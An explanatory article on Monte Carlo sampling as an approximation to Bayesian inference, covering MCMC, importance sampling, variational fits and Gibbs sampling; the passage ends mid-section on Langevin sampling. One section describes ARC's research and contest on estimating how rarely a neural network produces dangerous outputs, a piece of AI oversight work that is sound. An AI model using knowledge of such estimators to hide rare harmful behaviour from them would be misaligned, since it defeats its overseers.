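# Monte Carlo sampling as an approximation to Bayesian inference: accuracy and time in statistics, minds and machines

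## What a posterior distribution is and three ways to compute with it

Bayesian inference is a way of reasoning under uncertainty by assigning a probability to every possibility and revising those probabilities when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule, which governs the revision, is simple to write down, but calculating the exact result is often too slow to be useful. Much of the work on Bayesian methods in statistics, psychology, neuroscience and machine learning is therefore about approximation. Monte Carlo sampling, one of the most common approximations, replaces the full set of probabilities with a collection of random draws. The approximation improves with more draws, so a sampler can improve its answer by running for longer, without new evidence.

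### Bayes' rule

The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* has a homely example: someone gets up at night and looks for the light switch in the dark. Suppose she sees a short, dim edge on the wall, and that it can only be the switch, the side of a picture frame or a shadow. Her memory of the room gives these three possibilities probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before she looks. That is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each possibility: say a switch would produce an edge like this one with probability 0.8, and a frame or a shadow with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

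p(s | x) = p(x | s) p(s) / Σ p(x | s′) p(s′)

Here s is a possibility, x is the evidence, and the sum in the denominator runs over every possibility s′. The left-hand side is the posterior.

| Possibility | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Picture frame | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Shadow | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
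| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.50 | 1.00 |

People use a posterior to make predictions, such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. They also use it to make decisions. Whether to reach for the edge depends on the 0.12 chance of knocking down a picture and on how much that would matter. A third use is to state confidence, such as the probability that an unknown quantity lies between two limits. Martin, Frazier and Robert (2022) point out in *Computing Bayes* that most of these calculations average some function over the posterior, weighting every possibility by its probability. The function might be the loss from an action, or it might be 1 inside the limits and 0 outside them. An approximation that gets such averages right is good enough for most purposes, even if it doesn't give the posterior itself.

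### Why the denominator is the hard part

The numerator is usually easy to compute for any single possibility, since it takes one prior, one likelihood and one multiplication. The denominator needs the same product for every possibility, which is trivial with three candidates, but the visual system faces far more. In the textbook's version of the problem, it has to work out the orientation of the edge at each point of the scene, and M possible orientations at each of N locations give M^N combinations. Eight orientations at twenty locations make more than 10^18. A program that went through a billion combinations every second would need over 36 years, and a twenty-first location would increase that to nearly 300.

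The locations are not independent, because neighbouring pieces of an edge tend to line up. This alignment makes a contour recognisable against clutter, but it also means the problem cannot be split into twenty small ones, one for each location.

Other everyday problems grow in the same way. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) notes that six variables allow over three million different causal structures (ways in which some of the variables could cause others), and that just ten objects can be sorted into groups in over 100,000 ways. The amount of computation needed for an exact answer rises only in proportion to the number of hypotheses, so the difficulty comes entirely from how fast that number grows. For continuous quantities, the sum becomes an integral, and often no formula for the integral exists.

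A reasoner who doesn't know the denominator can still compare two hypotheses. From the products 0.40 and 0.06, she can conclude that the switch is between six and seven times as probable as the frame, because the denominator cancels when she divides one posterior probability by the other. She can't tell whether the switch has a probability of 80% or 8%, since that depends on everything else the edge might be. Sampling methods make extensive use of ratios of posterior probabilities.

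Clever bookkeeping can sometimes avoid the full enumeration, but there is no general escape: Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference in arbitrary belief networks, which are diagrams of variables and their direct dependencies, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This concerns the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that for certain classes of network some exact algorithms take less than exponential time. Variables strung out in a single chain are an easy case, since a program can do the sum one link at a time. (Approximation has hardness results of its own, which come up with the Markov chain example below.)

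### Exact, sampled and fitted answers

Exact inference computes the posterior, or an average over it, without approximation error. One way is to enumerate every hypothesis, as in the table. Another is to choose a prior and a likelihood whose product has a known formula, which statisticians call a conjugate pair. Thomas Bayes' own problem was of this type. He wanted the probability that an unknown chance of success lies between two limits, given a record of successes and failures. The posterior has a simple closed form, but according to Martin and colleagues, he could calculate the probability he wanted only when the successes or the failures were few, and otherwise had to settle for upper and lower bounds. So a formula for the posterior does not guarantee a formula for the quantity of interest. Enumeration is also risky when time is short, because a program stopped halfway may have missed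 the hypotheses that carry most of the probability.

Sampling draws possibilities at random, each with its posterior probability, and uses the proportions among the draws to approximate the posterior. In the dark bedroom, ten draws might be seven switches, two frames and a shadow. The Monte Carlo estimate of the switch's probability is then 0.7. The exact value is 0.80, and the difference of 0.1 is called Monte Carlo error. More draws tend to reduce this error, and the coin example in the next section shows how quickly. The same draws can be used to estimate any other average over the posterior. For example, the mean of an action's loss across the draws is an estimate of its expected loss.

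Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can draw from the posterior without computing it first, because it uses only ratios. From its current possibility, the algorithm proposes another at random. If the proposal has the higher product of prior and likelihood, the algorithm moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the proposal's product divided by the current one's, and if it stays, it counts the current possibility again. From the frame it always accepts a proposal of the switch, and from the switch it accepts the frame with probability 0.06/0.40, or 0.15. Suppose the chain is at the switch 80% of the time and at the frame 12% of the time, and that it proposes either of the other two possibilities with equal chance. Moves from switch to frame then occur in proportion to 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12, and moves back in proportion to 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. Moves between the other pairs balance too,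 so once the chain has these proportions it keeps them, and they are the posterior. The algorithm never uses the denominator, 0.50. Each draw depends on the one before it, so a given number of draws is less informative than the same number of independent ones.

Metropolis and four co-authors published this algorithm in 1953 for physics calculations about interacting particles. Mainstream statisticians realised how widely it applied only after a 1990 paper by Gelfand and Smith, according to *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008).

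Variational inference does without random draws from the posterior and treats the problem as one of fitting. The user chooses a family of simple distributions, and an optimiser searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s) log [ q(s) / p(s | x) ]

In words, the formula averages the logarithm of the ratio between the approximation q and the posterior p, weighting each possibility by its probability under q. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping q and p changes the result. The formula contains the posterior, which is hard to compute because of its denominator, but the denominator only adds a constant that is the same for every q. An optimiser can therefore ignore it and still find the best member of the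 family, as Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) explain in *Variational Inference*.

Suppose that in the bedroom example, to save effort, the family contains only distributions that give the frame and the shadow equal probability. The closest member gives the switch about 0.803 and each of the others about 0.098. That is a good answer, but running the optimiser longer will not recover the difference between 0.12 and 0.08, because no member of the family can represent it.

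The practical choice between MCMC and variational inference depends largely on whether accuracy or speed matters more. MCMC draws are guaranteed to follow the posterior in the long run, while variational inference has no such guarantee but tends to be faster. Blei and colleagues would use MCMC on a small data set that took twenty years to collect, where precision is worth waiting for, and variational inference on a billion text documents that feed a search engine. They warn that variational inference generally underestimates the spread of the posterior, so its results tend to be overconfident, but say this may be acceptable for some tasks.

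All of these methods start afresh on each new problem, whereas amortised inference does most of the computation in advance. In a typical scheme, a program draws unknowns from the prior, simulates data from each, and trains a neural network on many such pairs until it can turn data into an estimate, or an approximate posterior, in a single pass. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, report that for point estimates training takes from a few minutes to a few hours, after which the network is typically at least a hundred times faster than conventional methods. They give the example of a NASA satellite that takes about a million light spectra a day, each of which needs its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide. The training time is easy to justify there, but may not be for a single data set. Almost all the time goes into training, and once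 the network has given its one-pass answer, extra time does not improve it.

### Limited evidence and limited computation

The estimate of 0.7 after ten draws falls short of certainty for two unrelated reasons. First, the room is dark, so even a perfect calculation would give the switch a probability of only 0.80. The uncertainty that remains after a perfect calculation is called evidence-limited, and here only more light would change it. Second, ten draws are few, so the estimate is 0.7 instead of 0.80. This error is computation-limited, meaning that a better calculation would remove it.

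In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make the same distinction using a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. The output might depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, which no amount of thinking will reveal. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which a reasoner can work out without observing anything. They add that standard probability theory can't represent the second kind of uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of every true mathematical statement as of 1 + 1 = 2. An ideal Bayesian would therefore already know the digit, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to believe while the calculation is unfinished.

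Researchers have tried to supply one. *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (2015) describes methods that attach probabilities to the result of an incomplete computation, as statisticians do to unknown quantities in the world. In *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022) did this for a standard technique for learning an unknown function from data. Their algorithm reports a total uncertainty that is the sum of two parts, one due to finite data and the other to finite computation. Each further step reduces the computational part, which reaches zero after at most as many steps as there are data points, while the part due to finite data does not change. They criticize the common practice of treating the approximate posterior as the real one and ignoring the computational part.

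Outside such algorithms, evidence and computation are easy to confuse because time usually brings more of both. A person who stares at a dim wall for longer may be gathering more light, or working out what the light she already has implies. Lengyel, Popović and colleagues (2015), in *On the role of time in perceptual decision making*, showed mathematically that average error falls with time in both cases, so we can't tell from the fall alone which is happening.

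When no new evidence is coming in, the posterior is static, so any systematic improvement with time has to come from computation. This is the case for a statistician with a finished data set. Lengyel and colleagues argue that it soon becomes the case for someone looking at an unchanging picture, because perception limits how much information they can extract from it. Even then, more computation only brings the estimate closer to the posterior, which can favour the wrong answer. In the dark bedroom, a sampler that ran all night would settle on 0.80 for the switch even if the edge belonged to a picture frame. Changing that would take new evidence, such as a look with a torch.

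## Independent draws: estimating the bias of a coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets seven heads. The unknown is the coin's bias θ, its long-run proportion of heads, and before the tosses she gives every value between 0 and 1 the same probability. This is Thomas Bayes' problem again, and the posterior is

p(θ | 7 heads in 10) = 1320 θ⁷ (1 − θ)³

This curve is the Beta(8, 4) distribution. It peaks at 0.7, its mean is 8/12, or 0.667, and its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 0.131. The probability that the coin favours heads, meaning that θ is above 0.5, is 1816/2048, or 0.887. The coin is a good test case because we can calculate these numbers without sampling and so see the Monte Carlo error.

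Independent draws are easy to make here. A program generates eleven random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the eighth smallest, which follows the Beta(8, 4) distribution exactly. The average of N such draws is the Monte Carlo estimate of the mean.

### Why the error falls with the square root of the number of draws

The posterior has exact mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the draws θ₁, …, θ_N have average m. Each draw has expected value μ, so their sum has expected value Nμ and m has expected value μ. The estimate m is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many runs.

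The size of a typical error comes from the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Variances of independent quantities add, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N²:

Var(m) = (σ² + … + σ²) / N² = Nσ² / N² = σ² / N

The typical error is the square root of this, σ/√N. The same formula works for any other average over the posterior. To estimate the chance that the coin favours heads, the program counts each draw as 1 if it is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. These ones and zeros have a standard deviation of 0.317.

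| Draws | Typical error, mean bias | Typical error, chance the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.317 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0032 |

Each further decimal digit costs a hundred times as much work. The later digits are often not worth having. Ten tosses leave an uncertainty of 0.131 about the bias, and with 100 draws the Monte Carlo error adds only one per cent to that variance. (Someone who only has to choose between two options can often manage with far fewer draws.)

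Two theorems support this use of averages. By the law of large numbers, the average of the draws converges to the exact mean with probability 1 as N grows. By the central limit theorem, the errors for large N follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ/√N, for any posterior with finite variance. About 95% of runs with 100 draws will therefore land within 0.026 of the exact mean. A program can estimate σ from the same draws, so it can attach an error bar to its answer without knowing the exact value. In *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo*, Owen (2019) lists the central limit theorem among the reasons why Monte Carlo is hard for newer methods of numerical integration to beat.

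### A fitted curve and its permanent error

The Laplace approximation is an alternative that takes little computation. It fits a normal curve centred at the peak of the posterior, 0.7, and sets the curve's width from the curvature of the log posterior there. The second derivative at the peak is −7/0.7² − 3/0.3², or about −47.6, which gives a variance of 1/47.6 and a standard deviation of 0.145.

Under this curve, the chance that the coin favours heads is 0.916, against an exact value of 0.887. The error arises because the exact posterior has a longer tail towards low values, whereas a normal curve is symmetrical. The fitted curve also gives a probability of about 2% to biases above 1, which are impossible. More tosses would make the posterior more symmetrical and the fit closer, but more computation on the same data would not reduce the error of 0.029.

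Sampling is much less accurate than the fitted curve at first. Its typical error falls to the curve's level after about 115 draws, although roughly one run in three is still less accurate than the curve at that point. By 1,000 draws, about one run in 300 is. The fitted curve is therefore the better choice when there is time for only a few dozen draws, but not when there is time for a thousand. For the mean, sampling catches up sooner, after about 15 draws, because the curve's centre is off by 0.033.

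### Grids and the number of unknowns

For one coin, the best of the simple approximations is a regular grid. Computing θ⁷(1 − θ)³ at the ten values 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, then rescaling the results to add up to one, gives a mean of 0.6664, an error of about 0.00025. Random sampling would typically need about 267,000 draws to be as accurate. The grid is less accurate for the probability that the coin favours heads (0.891, an error of 0.004), because the quantity being averaged jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 0.5, but sampling still needs about 5,500 draws to match it.

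A grid becomes hard to compute when there are several unknowns, because the combinations multiply, as they did for the edges in a visual scene. Ten possible biases for each of twenty coins make 10^20 grid points.

A grid of N points over d unknowns has only N^(1/d) values along each one. If the error falls with the square of the spacing, as it does for many simple rules on smooth functions, it is proportional to N^(−2/d). Sampling error is proportional to N^(−1/2), so the grid's error shrinks faster with up to three unknowns, at the same rate with four, and more slowly with five or more.

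The formula σ²/N holds for any number of unknowns. With twenty coins, each draw is a list of twenty biases, and 100 draws still give the posterior mean of any one bias to within about 0.013. This is the main reason people use Monte Carlo for large problems. But the program must be able to draw from the posterior, which is usually the hard part in large problems.

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods are a compromise between a full grid and random sampling: they use a rule to spread points evenly without building the whole grid. For smooth functions of a few unknowns, the error falls almost in proportion to 1/N, so another digit of accuracy takes about ten times the work, compared with a hundred times for random sampling. The theoretical advantage weakens as the number of unknowns grows, and the practical gain in high dimensions varies considerably between problems.

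### Rare events and importance sampling

Sampling works worst when estimating a small probability. The chance that this coin's bias is below 0.2 is about 0.00024. With 1,000 draws, there is a 79% chance that none will fall below 0.2, in which case the estimate is zero. The typical error with N draws, relative to the probability p being estimated, is about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10% requires 100/p draws, or about 425,000 here.

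Importance sampling gets around this by drawing from a different distribution, called the proposal, and correcting for the change. If the program draws from a proposal q when the posterior is p, it multiplies each result by the weight p(θ)/q(θ) before averaging:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ)

The weights are smaller for values that q produces too often and larger for values it produces too seldom, so the estimate is still unbiased. To study biases below 0.2, the program can draw uniformly between 0 and 0.2, so that every draw is informative. A draw of 0.2 has about ninety times the weight of a draw of 0.1, because the posterior is that much higher there. This proposal gives 10% precision with about 300 draws instead of 425,000.

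The method is also useful when a program cannot draw from the posterior. The program can draw from the prior, weight each draw by its likelihood, and divide by the sum of the weights, which cancels the denominator of Bayes' rule.

How many draws this takes depends on how different the proposal is from the posterior. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that the number is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the posterior, averaged over the posterior. Substantially more draws are enough, but with substantially fewer the estimate will probably be wrong for at least some functions. The result is sharp when the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average, which is common in large systems.

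For a single coin, with the prior as the proposal, D is 0.64 and exp(D) is about 1.9, so drawing from the prior takes little extra computation. But divergences add up over independent unknowns. With twenty coins, each showing seven heads in ten, D is 12.7 and sampling needs a few hundred thousand draws, give or take a factor of ten or so. With fifty coins it needs more than 10^13. Hardly any draws from the prior have all fifty biases in the right region, and the few that come closest get nearly all the weight. The square-root law still holds, but it only becomes useful after an enormous number of draws.

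A failing run may also go unnoticed. Users often check convergence by computing the variance of the weighted results, but Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that this check is inherently unreliable. If a sample misses the region with the large weights, its variance can be small. Even the exact variance, when someone can calculate it, can greatly overstate the number of draws needed. One of their examples uses tosses of a fair coin to estimate averages for a biased one. With 100 tosses and a bias of 0.7, the variance formula gives about 2.8 million draws, while exp(D) is around 3,700.

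For a rare event, D compares the proposal with the part of the posterior where the event happens. If the program draws from the coin's posterior itself, exp(D) is 1/0.000235, or about 4,250, which is also the average number of draws needed to get the first bias below 0.2. If it draws evenly from between 0 and 0.2 instead, exp(D) is about 3. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) has since filled a gap in this theory with a simple necessary and sufficient condition.

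### Whether a rational agent should need randomness

Random numbers contain no information about the coin, so it's odd that they should help anyone reason about it, and some Bayesians have concluded that they shouldn't. O'Hagan argued this in a 1987 paper, *Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound*, about a decade after Bayesian statisticians became aware of the method.

One of his complaints is that the estimate from importance sampling depends on the proposal, the distribution from which the points are drawn. Suppose two statisticians evaluate the same function at the same points, but one drew the points from a uniform distribution and the other from a bell curve. Importance sampling gives them different estimates, even though they know the same things about the function and how they chose the points has no bearing on its average.

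His other complaint is that Monte Carlo ignores where the points are. In the dark-bedroom example, a sampler that has drawn the switch, the frame and the shadow once each has already computed all three products of prior and likelihood. Dividing each product by their sum would give the exact posterior. The sampler instead keeps counting draws, so drawing the same possibility again changes its estimate even though the repeat adds no information.

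O'Hagan instead treated the unknown average as something to infer, an approach now called Bayesian quadrature. The user starts with a prior over functions, usually a Gaussian process, which encodes the assumption that nearby inputs have similar outputs. She then evaluates the function at points she chooses and applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior for the average, with a mean and a spread. Evaluating the same point again adds no information, and if the function is smooth, a few evaluations can be enough.

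The drawback of Bayesian quadrature is the time its inference takes. Owen points out that methods based on Gaussian processes commonly take time proportional to the cube of the number of evaluations, so twice as many evaluations take eight times as long, compared with twice as long for a sampler. If each evaluation is an hour-long simulation, the extra arithmetic is negligible and Bayesian quadrature makes sense. If an evaluation takes a microsecond, a sampler can make millions of them before Bayesian quadrature has solved its equations. The error bar in Bayesian quadrature also depends on the smoothness assumption, while the central limit theorem needs only a finite variance. So O'Hagan is right that Monte Carlo wastes information, but using that information can take longer than drawing more samples.

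Yudkowsky (2008) makes the argument more generally in the blog post *Worse Than Random*. He considers a lock with 160,000 possible combinations and an algorithm that tries 0-0-0-0 over and over. Random guessing would be better, but only because the original algorithm doesn't use the knowledge that 0-0-0-0 has already failed. Trying the combinations in order uses this knowledge fully, because it never repeats a failed guess. It succeeds after about 80,000 attempts on average and 160,000 at most, whereas random guessing takes 160,000 on average and has a 37% chance of failing that many times in a row. His principle is that anyone who knows enough to see that randomness would help can use the same knowledge to design a better algorithm without it. He makes exceptions for intelligent adversaries and for cases where using all the available knowledge takes more effort than it is worth.

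Computer scientists have theorems that seem to contradict this. Yudkowsky took one of them up the next day in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts. It gives each of them a weight of 1, goes with the side that has more weight, and halves the weight of every expert who turns out to be wrong. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes it is at most n(3/4)^M. If the best expert has made m mistakes, that expert alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Putting the two together gives

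M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ n)

A randomised version picks each side with a probability equal to its share of the weight. Its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n, where n is the number of experts and m is the number of mistakes the best expert makes. With 16 experts, the best of whom is wrong 20 times, the upper bound is 57 mistakes for the original and 33 expected mistakes for the randomised version.

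Yudkowsky replies that the proofs cover the worst case, in which the environment behaves like an opponent who can foresee the algorithm's choices but not its random numbers. If the opponent can also see the random numbers, the randomized algorithm's better bound no longer holds. In an ordinary environment, he expects the original, non-randomized algorithm to do better. If 75% of the weight is on one side and that side is right 75% of the time, always choosing it gives 75% accuracy, while choosing it at random with 75% probability and the other side otherwise gives only 62.5%.

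This is correct about ordinary environments, but the gap between the guarantees isn't only due to loose bounds. If one expert always says yes, another always says no, and the environment always does the opposite of what a deterministic algorithm predicts, the algorithm is wrong every time, while the better expert is wrong at most half the time. So no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a multiple of the best expert's mistakes below two, while the randomised one guarantees 1.39, plus a term that doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

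The same thing can happen in numerical integration without an opponent. Suppose the quantity to average over the coin's posterior is sin²(10πθ), which rises and falls ten times between 0 and 1. Its exact average is very close to 0.5. All ten points of the grid above happen to fall on its peaks, so the grid gives an answer of 1. Ten random draws would typically miss by about 0.11. Someone who knew about the oscillation would move the grid, but for any fixed set of points, some other function would produce a large error. Random draws have an error bound that holds for any function of known variance.

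The two sides are largely asking for different things. If problems come from a known distribution, a randomised algorithm's average performance is an average over its possible strings of random numbers, so at least one string must do at least as well as that average. A deterministic algorithm can use that string every time, but finding it may take a great deal of work, and there may be no string that does well on every problem. An agent with unlimited computing power and a prior it trusted would have a use for random numbers only against an opponent, but an agent without one or the other has a sound reason to use them. In practice, true randomness is rarely the issue, since most Monte Carlo programs use pseudorandom generators, which are deterministic. These programs are protected because their points have no pattern likely to match one in the problem.

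### Deterministic estimates at equal computing cost

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, has turned the philosophical argument into a measurable target. It wants to estimate how often a neural network would do something dangerous, which may be far too rarely for sampling to detect. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published in November 2025, proposes a "matching sampling principle". This is the conjecture that, for any network, some estimator can match the average squared error of a sampler that runs the network on N random inputs. The estimator would take about as long as the sampler, but would reason from the network's structure, and it would need a short enough explanation of that structure. One of the paper's footnotes cites *Worse Than Random*.

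Knowing the structure of a problem can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Direct sampling would need about 10^18 runs to produce one catastrophic output. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about a million runs per condition, and multiply the estimates.

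According to ARC, its kind of estimator would also treat evidence differently from a sampler. Suppose a network has n-bit inputs, the available explanation suggests an average output of 0, and a hundred test inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, assuming the hundred are typical. ARC's estimator would give 100/2^n, because the explanation provides no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those hundred. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation for this to exist, but the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer, so much of the difficulty shifts to finding explanations.

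The first substantial test used multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) gave such networks random weights and estimated their average output over normally distributed inputs. Without running the network on any input, their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the means and covariances of the units, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution.

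For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the algorithm provably reaches the same error as sampling in less time, by a factor equal to the width of the network. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used more standard ones. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. Quasi-Monte Carlo points improved on random ones by a factor of 1 to 10. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

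The advantage was largest on rare events. Once a probability falls below 1/N, an estimate from N samples has a larger typical error than guessing zero. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695 with a relative error under 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has yet optimised them for real hardware.

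ARC then opened the problem to the public in a contest that allowed any method, and said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The first main phase, in the summer of 2026, used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and its results were evidence against that expectation. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's digest of the published entries, describes tests by a group called Team Puffi. Random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of a fixed set of evenly spread inputs. The group's layer-by-layer estimator, though clearly better than ARC's, gave nearly eight times the error of the fixed set. The successful method was deterministic, but it still ran the network on many inputs and averaged the results, so it is closer to quasi-Monte Carlo than to what ARC had in mind.

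AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* set the second phase's closing date at 17 October 2026. This phase moved to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, which suit ARC's approach much better. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the approach's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power of the highest cumulant order it tracks. That ratio fell from 1/8 to 1/64. In September the one-person team 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that it was in about tenth place with a third-order version of the algorithm.

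All of these networks had random weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current algorithms would drop them. To fix this, ARC proposes building an explanation alongside the network and updating it at every training step, but it has not yet got this to work.

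## Dependent draws: two correlated unknowns, a Markov chain and a variational fit

A program could draw directly from the coin's posterior by sorting eleven random numbers, but such recipes exist only for standard distributions. More often, a program can compute the product of prior and likelihood for any given possibility but can't generate possibilities with the right frequencies. Drawing from the prior and reweighting works for one coin but fails for fifty. Markov chain Monte Carlo gets around this by making each draw depend on the one before.

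### Metropolis–Hastings step by step

In the dark-bedroom example, the algorithm proposed a move from the switch to the frame as often as the reverse. Hastings removed this restriction in 1970. Write h(x) for the product of prior and likelihood at x, and q(x, y) for the probability of proposing y from x. Geyer, in *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, describes the update in three steps:

1. From the current possibility x, propose another, y, at random.
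2. Compute r = h(y) q(y, x) / [h(x) q(x, y)].
3. Move to y with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1. Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

The posterior is p(x) = h(x)/Z, where Z is the denominator of Bayes' rule, which cancels from r as it did in the bedroom.

The q terms correct for lopsided proposals. Suppose the program proposes the switch two times in three when it is at the frame, but proposes the frame only half the time when it is at the switch. For a move from switch to frame, r is (0.06 × 2/3)/(0.40 × 1/2), or 0.2. These moves then occur at a rate of 0.80 × 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.08, and moves back occur at a rate of 0.12 × 2/3 = 0.08. With the uncorrected acceptance probability of 0.15, the rates would be 0.06 and 0.08, and the chain would spend too much time at the switch.

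The balance holds for any pair. Moves from x to y occur at the rate

p(x) q(x, y) min(1, r) = min[ p(x) q(x, y), p(y) q(y, x) ]

and the right-hand side stays the same when x and y change places. So once the draws follow the posterior, they continue to. For a chain to get there from an arbitrary start, it must also be able to reach every region, and it must not cycle, as Margossian (2026), in *STAT 547*, explains. A chain that always goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 has the uniform distribution as its balance point, but anyone who knows where it started can predict its position for ever.

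Counting x again after a rejection is essential. A program that kept proposing until it could move would no longer preserve the posterior.

### Gibbs sampling on a narrow ridge

Gibbs sampling is a special case that never rejects a proposal. It updates one unknown at a time, drawing the new value from that unknown's posterior distribution given the current values of all the others. The proposal probabilities are then in the same ratio as the posterior probabilities, so r is always 1. Geman and Geman introduced the method in 1984. According to Geyer, much of their paper was about finding the posterior's peak, and statisticians took some time to see that the method sampled the whole posterior.

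Suppose a posterior has two unknowns, x and y, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The slope and intercept of a fitted line are often correlated like this. The exact answer is known, which makes the example a useful test. The product of prior and likelihood is proportional to

h(x, y) = exp[ −(x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.38 ]

On a map, this is a ridge along the diagonal. Its variance is 1.9 along its length and 0.1 across it, so it is about 4.4 times as long as it is wide.

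Given x, the other unknown is normal with mean 0.9x and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the same holds the other way round. One sweep of the Gibbs sampler draws y and then x:

y′ = 0.9x + √0.19 e₁

x′ = 0.9y′ + √0.19 e₂ = 0.81x + 0.9√0.19 e₁ + √0.19 e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are fresh standard normal random numbers. The chain keeps 81% of its displacement in each sweep. The noise has variance 0.81 × 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.344, which equals 1 − 0.81², the amount needed to keep the variance of x at 1.

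*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows the same sampler with a correlation of 0.95. The chain moves up and down the ridge in small horizontal and vertical steps, and its draws contain little independent information even though it accepts every move. A high acceptance rate therefore does not prove that a sampler is fast.

Qin and Jones (2020) proved in *Convergence Rates of Two-Component MCMC Samplers* that, with two blocks of unknowns, alternating between them converges faster than picking a block at random each time. In this example, their formula gives (1 + √0.81)/2 = 0.95 for each random update, or about 0.90 for two, compared with 0.81 for a sweep. Random picking therefore takes about twice as long to lose the influence of the starting point.

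**Burn-in.** If the chain starts at x = 10, its expected position after n sweeps is 10 × 0.81ⁿ. That is 1.2 after ten sweeps and falls below 0.1 after 22. Most users discard such early draws. (Some psychologists think people stop thinking during this phase, which would keep their estimates close to wherever they started.)

Geyer regards burn-in as harmless but unnecessary, and prefers to start a run where an earlier one ended. If the program keeps every draw, the bad start adds 10 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 10/0.19, or about 53, to the expected sum of the draws. In an average over 1,000 draws this is a bias of 0.053, while the typical random error, calculated below, is 0.098. With 10,000 draws the bias is 0.005 and the random error 0.031. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the random error only in proportion to 1/√N, so the effect of the start becomes negligible in a long run. Cowles,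 Roberts and Rosenthal (1997) recommend using a separate pilot run to choose how many draws to discard, because some ways of choosing the number from the chain itself bias the results.

**Autocorrelation.** After burn-in, the draws have the right distribution but still resemble their neighbours. Draws k sweeps apart have a correlation of 0.81ᵏ. The variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair, counted twice, so for a long run the average m has

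Var(m) ≈ (1/N) (1 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.81² + …) = (1/N) × (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = 9.5/N

Independent draws would give 1/N. About 9.5 sweeps are therefore equivalent to one independent draw, and 1,000 sweeps have an effective sample size of 105. The square-root law from the coin example still applies, with the effective sample size in place of N.

### Following the slope

Gibbs sampling and simple Metropolis–Hastings both move in a random walk, which typically gets only about √n steps from its start after n steps. If the steps can be no longer than the width of a ridge, travelling along a ridge 100 times as long as it is wide takes on the order of 10,000 steps.

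Langevin sampling uses the gradient of the log posterior, the direction in which it rises fastest. Each step moves a little uphill and adds noise:

z′ = z + ε ∇log h(z) + √(2ε) e

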